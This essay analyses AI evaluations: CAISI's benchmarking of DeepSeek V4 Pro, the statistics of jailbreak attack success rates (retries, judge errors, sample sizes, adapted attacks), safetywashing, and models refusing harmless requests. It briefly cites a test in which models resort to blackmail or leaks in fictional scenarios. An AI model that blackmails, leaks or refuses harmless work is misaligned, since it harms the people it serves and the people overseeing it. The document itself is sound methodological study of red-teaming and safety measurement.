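V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on the first three tests and 4 points on the other six. It trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 16 points on the first three but leads by less than a point on the other six. Someone who saw only those six would agree that V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6, while someone who saw only the first three would put it well behind.

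CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. Such a commitment prevents a tester from running 15 tests and publishing only the six that suit it. CAISI does not point to a dated public record of the commitment, so outsiders have to take its word for it.

A commitment of this kind also doesn't stop a tester from choosing tests by their expected results. CAISI had already found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models were furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. A tester who knew this could predict that a suite with many such tasks would put the next DeepSeek model at a disadvantage. There is no evidence that CAISI chose its suite for this reason, and a government body concerned with national security has an obvious reason to test hacking.

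One of CAISI's charts is more directly selective. It compares benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which V4 Pro looks about as good as the best US models, with benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The suite also included the six tests with small gaps, so the chart makes the contrast look sharper than it is. CAISI's overall estimate uses the full suite.

### How the domains count

CAISI sorted its benchmarks into five domains. It gave each domain the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its domain. Averaging the gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in this way shows the effect:

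| Domain | Number of tests | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 39 points |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 33 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 2 |

The average gap is 14.4 points if all nine tests count equally and 20 points if the five domains count equally. Weighting the domains equally raises the share of the three tests with the largest gaps from a third of the total weight to half. CAISI's actual estimate comes from a simple form of item response theory fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, not from an average of percentages, but the weights affect that estimate too.

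Equal domain weights are easy to defend. Without them, three very similar mathematics contests would count three times as much as cybersecurity, only because contest problems are plentiful. But someone else could choose different domains. Leaving out abstract reasoning reduces the average gap from 20 points to 16.8, and leaving out cybersecurity instead reduces it to 15.3. Counting only science and mathematics reduces it to less than 4 points.

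### Why the gaps are so uneven

One reason is that some tests have become too easy. GPT-5.5 scores between 96% and 100% on the three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, so these four tests would show a small gap between any two strong models.

Ceilings don't explain the other two small gaps, on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 scores 81% and 79% on these, almost the same as its 78% on PortBench and 79% on ARC-AGI-2. But V4 Pro is within 7 points of it on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, and more than 30 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A higher score was also possible on SWE-Bench Verified, where CAISI later measured 90% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

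Preparation for the public tests could account for this pattern. SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience are public, while PortBench is private and ARC Prize has shown the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in question to only a few outside parties. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro heavily on material resembling the public tests, we would expect it to score lower on the private ones. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both measure software engineering, and V4 Pro scores 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5.5 scores only 3 points lower.

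But the other two models also do worse on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. Opus 4.6 scores 19 points lower, and GPT-5.4 mini scores 32 points lower, slightly more than V4 Pro's drop. Since GPT-5.4 mini is about as capable as V4 Pro overall, its drop suggests that the private test is simply harder for models at that level. OpenAI may have prepared GPT-5.4 mini as heavily as DeepSeek prepared V4 Pro, but there is no sign in the table that DeepSeek prepared its model more. The largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation either.

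The harness is another possible cause, because CAISI ran every model in the same basic agent loop with the same token budgets, and V4 Pro might do better in a harness that suits it. Reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score doesn't test for this, because GPQA-Diamond needs no agent. However, CAISI used the same agent for SWE-Bench Verified, where the gap is only 7 points. The harness also can't explain the 33-point gap on ARC-AGI-2, which isn't one of CAISI's agent tests.

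Chance explains little of the large gaps. The 34-point gap on PortBench, for example, has a standard error of about 6 points, based on figures CAISI published later.

V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is less certain than the other scores, because CAISI estimated it from results on a subset of the challenges using item response theory. If the true score were 42%, the average gap across the five domains would fall from 20 points to 18. Even without this test, gaps of 33 and 34 points remain on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so the pattern does not depend on the estimated score.

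The most likely explanation is that V4 Pro is really weaker than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 at hard, unfamiliar tasks, and that this does not show up on the easier tests. Preparation may have added to the difference, but CAISI's table cannot show by how much. Judging by the table, a company has little reason to avoid V4 Pro for answering science questions, but a strong reason to avoid it for porting large programs.

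### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a US model. It excluded every US model that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

A rule makes it harder to pick the comparison model that gives the desired answer. GPT-5.4 mini is also a fair match in ability, scoring 749 on CAISI's scale to V4 Pro's 800, a difference within the margin of error. But the rule filters by price per token, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Suppose model X charges $6 per million tokens and needs 5,000 tokens for a task, while model Y charges $3.48 and needs 12,000. X costs 3 cents per task and Y costs 4.2 cents, yet a filter on token prices could exclude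 X as too expensive.

CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This stops a model from looking cheap because it gives up early, but it leaves out the money spent on failures. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, each model solves about a third of the challenges, so the comparison excludes about two-thirds of them or more. CAISI also left out PortBench, because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because technical problems had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run.

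The result is useful to a buyer who is choosing between V4 Pro and a US model of similar quality. It does not show whether another Chinese model would be cheaper still, or whether GPT-5.5 is worth its higher price. The result can also change with the models compared. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time, for similar performance.

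### Critics of CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It adds that CAISI's report suggests a widening gap between the US and China, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about CAISI's evaluations. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and a White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI may therefore find it easier to publish results that favour American models than results that don't.

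CAISI defends its results on the grounds that it committed to the suite in advance, included two benchmarks whose questions it regards as uncontaminated, gave every model the same agent and token budgets, and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs. Outsiders can repeat all of the three tests with large gaps except PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and ARC Prize can test V4 Pro on the same ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though CAISI averages the results differently from the official score.

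The disagreement about the trend may be smaller than it appears. The Decoder sees the gap widening in CAISI's chart, but CAISI writes only that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Artificial Analysis uses different tests and weights, so its index could show a different trend even if both it and CAISI measured accurately.

### Four months or eight?

The size of the gap has become a policy question. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. It is also hard to say how large the lead is, because the published estimates compare different groups of models:

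| Estimate | Models compared | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber only | June 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
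| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber only | 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The gap in months for GLM-5.2 is based on the release dates of the US models that CAISI considered similar to it. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months.

Counting a model's lag in months means finding the date when the leading models were last at its level. V4 Pro is eight months behind because GPT-5 was the first US model to reach V4 Pro's level. The result depends heavily on comparing with the leading models, since GPT-5.4 mini, which is about as capable as V4 Pro, came out only five weeks before it.

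Estimates also depend on what counts as having caught up. Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score gave a lag of six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on November 18, 2025, and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day of its release, and the gap keeps growing until a better open model appears. The ranges of plausible scores for the two models overlap widely, so the looser rule would probably treat them as tied and give a smaller gap.

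The stricter rule removes about half of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of tests may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Its figure also includes only models with enough public results, and leading closed developers don't always release their best models. CAISI's estimate is for a single model, while Epoch AI's is an average across five months of releases.

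Epoch AI's two estimates also differ from each other. Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. Today the two comparisons involve mostly the same models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US ones are closed. The overlap was smaller in 2023 and 2024, when US companies such as Meta were releasing strong open models. The average for China also includes the 14 months between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Because both averages go back to 2023, they are poor guides to the gap in 2026.

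Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives both models' scores. The exception is CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro's only score, 32%, is imputed. Yet CAISI's two evaluations might suggest that China caught up by two months between April and June 2026, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on June 16, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

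The benchmark suite also changed between the two evaluations. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5, does not appear in the results for GLM-5.2. CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. So the two Chinese models may be closer to each other than the dates of their US counterparts imply. To measure progress between them, CAISI would have to run both on the same suite and report both lags from the same analysis.

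Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, where scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, and reproduced Z.ai's results on two public tests.

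Later figures are no easier to compare. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated from METR's time horizons that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months, a forecast based partly on tighter export controls and on new obstacles to training on US models' output.

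The same article gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. This 18-point gap is much larger than the three-point gap between the best closed and open models in Mozilla's September report, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Scoring the September models by the new method would show how much of the increase comes from the new tests and how much from better US models.

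## When can two models' attack success rates be compared?

Claims about safety often rest on a model's attack success rate. To measure it, testers give the model requests that it should refuse, often altered to get past its training, and report the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is usually another AI model, because having people read thousands of responses would be too slow and expensive. Readers tend to take a lower rate as a sign of a safer model.

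Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which they define by three components. The success criteria determine which responses count as forbidden behaviour. The distribution of goals covers the harmful things attackers might ask for, and the test requests are a sample from it. The conditions include the attacker's resources and access to the model, and the model's settings and safeguards. The estimand also depends on how the tester combines several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

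Two attack success rates support a claim about relative safety if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its estimand. This requirement is not met if the judge makes more mistakes about one model than the other. Both requirements are necessary, so even a perfect judge does not make two rates comparable if their estimands differ.

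### Retries

Despite its name, the attack success rate usually counts goals, not attacks. If a tester makes k independent attempts at a goal, each with probability p of success, and counts the goal as achieved when any attempt works, the probability of success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 39% of the time. A system tested this way looks far worse than a system attacked only once with a 5% chance of success, even though any single attempt is five times less likely to succeed against the first system. If both systems face 50 attempts, the rates are 39% and 92%.

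This is the same calculation as for pass@k, and here too the opposite rule exists. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed, and also calls the result an attack success rate. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, ten attempts give a rate of almost 100% when one success is enough and 35% when all ten must succeed.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates based on one response per request with rates based on many. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. But they generated 392 responses per request with their own attack and picked the most promising, and only one with the established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding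 at least once in 392 responses.

They repeated the experiment to separate the effect of retries from the effect of decoding settings, such as temperature. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the original 49 settings and two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they gave a small chance of success to some requests that had almost none, and a small chance on each attempt becomes a large chance over 49 attempts. The smaller 7B model's single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so settings can also affect the success rate without retries.

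In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The study's baseline, one try with the unaltered request, reached 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, the rate was 83%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent advantage over the baseline seems to come from retries.

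### When some requests are harder than others

Giving every system the same number of attempts makes the estimands match, but the ranking may still depend on the number. These invented systems differ in how their weaknesses are spread over the requests:

| System | Success rate, one attempt | Success rate, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every request | 1% | 39% |
| 5% chance on every request | 5% | 92% |
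| 50% chance on a tenth of requests, none on the rest | 5% | 10% |

The first system is safer than the third against an attacker who tries once, but less safe against one who tries 50 times. The second and third systems have the same single-attempt rate but different 50-attempt rates, so nobody can calculate the 50-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate alone.

Real requests do vary widely in their chance of success. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell more slowly, because a few requests with a tiny chance of success kept failing for thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B had no such requests. Every request eventually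 succeeded against it, so its average fell faster than the other models' did.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the results of many attempts from fewer. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then follows:

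share left after N attempts ≈ share left after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is smaller when more of the requests are nearly impossible. If two systems both have a 60% success rate after 100 attempts, but α is 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the formula predicts 80% and 90% after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the success rate measured at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.0 points. It assigns zero chance to a request that failed 100 times, when the true chance may be 1 in 500. Automatic judges classified the attempts as successes or failures, so these errors measure how well each method predicts the judges' verdicts.

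### Requests that are not harmful

The validity of an attack success rate depends first on whether the requests are ones a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study, which were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering ten requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Chu and colleagues had cited an attack success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that OpenAI's ban on such uses was failing. A model that answers harmless requests helpfully gets a worse score on such a test than one that refuses them.

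Comparing one model's rates across categories has a similar problem. A model may have a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech only because the hate speech requests were more blatant and easier to recognise. The comparison makes more sense if each set of requests represents what real users ask for in that category.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful. For single attempts:

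observed rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the judge catches 80% of successful attacks on both models but flags more of model B's harmless responses:

| | True rate | False-positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 2% | 9.6% + 1.8% = 11.4% |
| Model B | 10% | 8% | 8.0% + 7.2% = 15.2% |

B is safer but looks worse. Nearly half of the responses counted as successful attacks on it are harmless. Checking that the judge has the same overall accuracy on both models isn't enough to rule out this kind of error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The observed rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each model.

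Retries make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never misbehaves will have a 64% attack success rate over 50 attempts.

Real judges are more accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified one kind of refusal from Claude 2.1 as a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it a higher one (64% against 36%).

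*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. With unaltered requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 58% on Gemma 27B's. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

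These accuracy figures are probably too low for a whole test, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also leaves out any harmful responses that the first judge missed. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) harmful, so the rest were false alarms. In one comparison of attacks, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

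A more complete correction solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For model B, this gives (15.2 − 8) / (80 − 8), or 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the two error rates from a human-labelled sample, and they give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. If the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, each model needs its own labelled sample.

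The correction can require many labels. In the example, suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses from each model, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each. The standard error of the corrected 2-point difference is then about 4.3 points. Even with unlimited scored responses, showing that B is safer would take about 1,400 harmful and 1,400 harmless labelled responses from each model. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-positive rate on B's responses, so labelling more of B's harmless responses would help most. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find where extra labels are most useful.

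### No failures in 300 trials

When attacks rarely succeed, a test may record no successes. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With 300 trials, that probability is 5% when p is about 1%, so if none succeed, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. For n trials with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

Finding no failures in one model is also weak evidence that it is safer than another. If A has no failures and B has two, in 300 trials each, chance could easily explain the difference. B would need at least six failures for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, just as a coin would have to land the same way six times in a row for us to suspect bias at that level.

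The upper bound is too low if the requests resemble each other. If 300 requests come from 30 templates and the correlation within a template is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 158 independent requests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. She compares two hypotheses, that the model's failure rate is p or that it is half of p. After no failures in 520 trials, the odds move towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. The number of trials needed to move the odds by a factor F is approximately:

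n ≈ 2 ln F / p

Moving the odds by a factor of 10 takes 458 trials at a rate of 1% and about 46,000 at 0.01%. A tester who can run at most 100,000 trials cannot move the odds by a factor of 2 for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even with a perfect result. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can provide useful evidence about fairly common failures, but that developers need other kinds of evidence about very rare, catastrophic ones.

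She also argues, correctly, that at a 1% rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But a 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. At rates below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and it counts against the model.

Comparing two models takes more trials than setting an upper bound for one. Even with a one-sided test, a tester needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. None of the eight test suites that Kaur examined is nearly that large. AdvBench, with 520 requests, has a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and HarmBench, with 400, has a 19% chance. If the rates are 8% and 4%, half of the suites are large enough. Kaur assumed these failure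 rates, and two of the suites do not measure attack success, so the results describe the effect of sample size and do not rank the suites.

Developers often leave out the numbers readers need for such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of related trials were correlated.

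Even the exception, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, is ambiguous. It reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 requests, or 1.2%, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each request. If a case means at least one harmful response out of five, between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses were harmful. A rival model tested with one response per request, 1% of them harmful, could therefore be either safer or less safe than Claude 2.

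### Identical or adapted attacks

Running the same attacks on every model can still give an unfair comparison if the attacks are public. A developer can train its model to refuse a published set of requests, much as it can prepare a model for a capability benchmark, and the model may still answer other versions of those requests. Its attack success rate would then fall without much change in how well it resists a new attacker.

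Identical attacks can also favour a model that differs from the one they were designed for. Feng and colleagues ran three automated attackers against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 attempts per request and two judges. The first attacker had been trained against Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the two models:

| Attacker | Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 75.2% | 100% |
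| First | 2 | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Second | 1 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Second | 2 | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Third | 1 | 99.97% | 98.7% |
| Third | 2 | 98.4% | 92.7% |

A tester who used only the first attacker would conclude that GPT-4.1-mini was much safer. With the second, the order depends on the judge, and with the third, Llama looks slightly safer. With 159 requests, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the gap of 25 points or more with the first attacker is too large for chance to explain. That attacker's training probably explains much of the gap, although we can't tell from the table how much.

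The alternative is to adapt the attacks to each model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, testing for toxic speech in English and French requires different prompts, but the two tests can share one definition of toxic speech. Similarly, evaluators can test two models with different attacks that represent the same threat, such as a skilled attacker with one day.

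The success rate being estimated then depends partly on the testers' effort. If testers spend 20 hours on model A and 5 on model B, a lower rate for B may mean only that they stopped sooner. Even with equal hours, the rates may not be comparable, because the testers may know one model family better or have access to the inner workings of only one model. Picking the best of many attacks can also inflate the success rate, as picking a developer's best run can, so testers should measure the chosen attack's success rate again on new requests.

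Adapted attacks also provide fewer independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial. Another trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. If ten campaigns against each model succeed nine times against A and five times against B, the 40-percentage-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

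Each campaign can provide much more evidence than a single fixed request, however, if it reliably distinguishes acceptable models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable models, those odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. Estimating how often a campaign breaks unsafe models requires running it on a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report such a result.

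I think attacks adapted to each model, with equal, stated budgets, are the better test of whether one model resists determined attackers more than another, because real attackers adapt too. Identical attacks take less work and are easier to repeat, and they suit a narrower question, such as whether an update has made a model more vulnerable to attacks that are already public.

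## What besides safety can raise or lower a model's safety score?

Even well-measured attack success rates can differ between two models for reasons other than safety. One model may be too weak to carry out a harmful task, or may refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. It may detect that it is being tested, or run behind a filter that the other model lacks. Similar problems affect scores for honesty, bias and other aspects of safety.

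### General capability

More capable models do better on many safety benchmarks simply because they answer more questions correctly. To find out how common this is, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled the benchmarks to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum accounts for about 71% of the variation between models and serves as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher means safer:

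| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, with human-written attacks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
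| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks are as closely related to capability as capability tests are. Ren and colleagues define "safetywashing" as presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined make this possible.

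The weaker correlations are uncertain. A correlation of −0.31 across 26 independent models would have a 95% interval from about −0.62 to 0.09, and models from the same family are not fully independent. The correlation for ETHICS is much more certain, with an interval from about 0.64 to 0.92.

The scoring rule alone can create a strong correlation. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. If c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then:

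Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, while another is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.21. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure that uses only the first term.

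Later work finds no consistent relationship between a model's scale or capability and its safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, some worsen, and many are flat or mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' Arena ratings and their safety. The relationship can also reverse between generations of one company's models. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse), but in the next generation Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53).

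The correlation between capability and safety scores also depends on which models a study includes and how it scores them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models labelled correctly correlated with their MMLU scores at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at 0.16 among 20. In a separate test of whether models resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, though that change could be due to chance.

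### When capability really makes a model safer

A safety score that rises with capability may still describe something real. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked 23 models to plan tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife near a child. A plan counts as safely completed only if it achieves the goal and avoids the danger. Across the models, the share of tasks safely completed was close to the product of two other rates:

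safe completion ≈ share of plans that work × share of plans that avoid danger

| Model | Plans that work | Plans that avoid danger | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% |

The larger Llama model has a much higher safety score than the smaller one, mostly because it plans better. If it had improved only at making plans that work, its score would still have reached 21.7%. The difference between DeepSeek's and GPT-5's scores comes almost entirely from how well they avoid danger, because nearly all of their plans work.

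An analyst can also adjust for capability statistically, by comparing each model's safety score with the score expected at its level of capability. Suppose the expected scores are 80 for model A and 70 for the less capable model B, and both models score exactly that. The two models are then tied after the adjustment, which is reasonable if the question is whether A's developer has improved safety beyond what comes with capability. But if A scores higher because it more often notices that a child can reach a knife, a family choosing a robot should still prefer A.

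Capability can also make a model more dangerous. More capable models correctly answer more of the questions in WMDP, a proxy measure of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Scores adjusted for capability would not penalize a strong model for having as much of this knowledge as other strong models, even though the knowledge could still help an attacker.

Capability may also correlate strongly with safer behaviour because the developers with the most computing power do the most safety training, rather than because capability itself makes models safer. In that case, adjusting for capability would remove some of the effect of that training. Ren and colleagues' correlations are consistent with both explanations.

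Capability does not fully explain safety scores, however. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA, differences between developers still accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail test and 57% on a test of resistance to attacks. These figures come from only seven developers. The two benchmarks also measure knowledge, so some of the remaining variation may reflect differences in other abilities.

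### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Readers therefore need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it answers harmful ones. Here is an invented example:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 1% |

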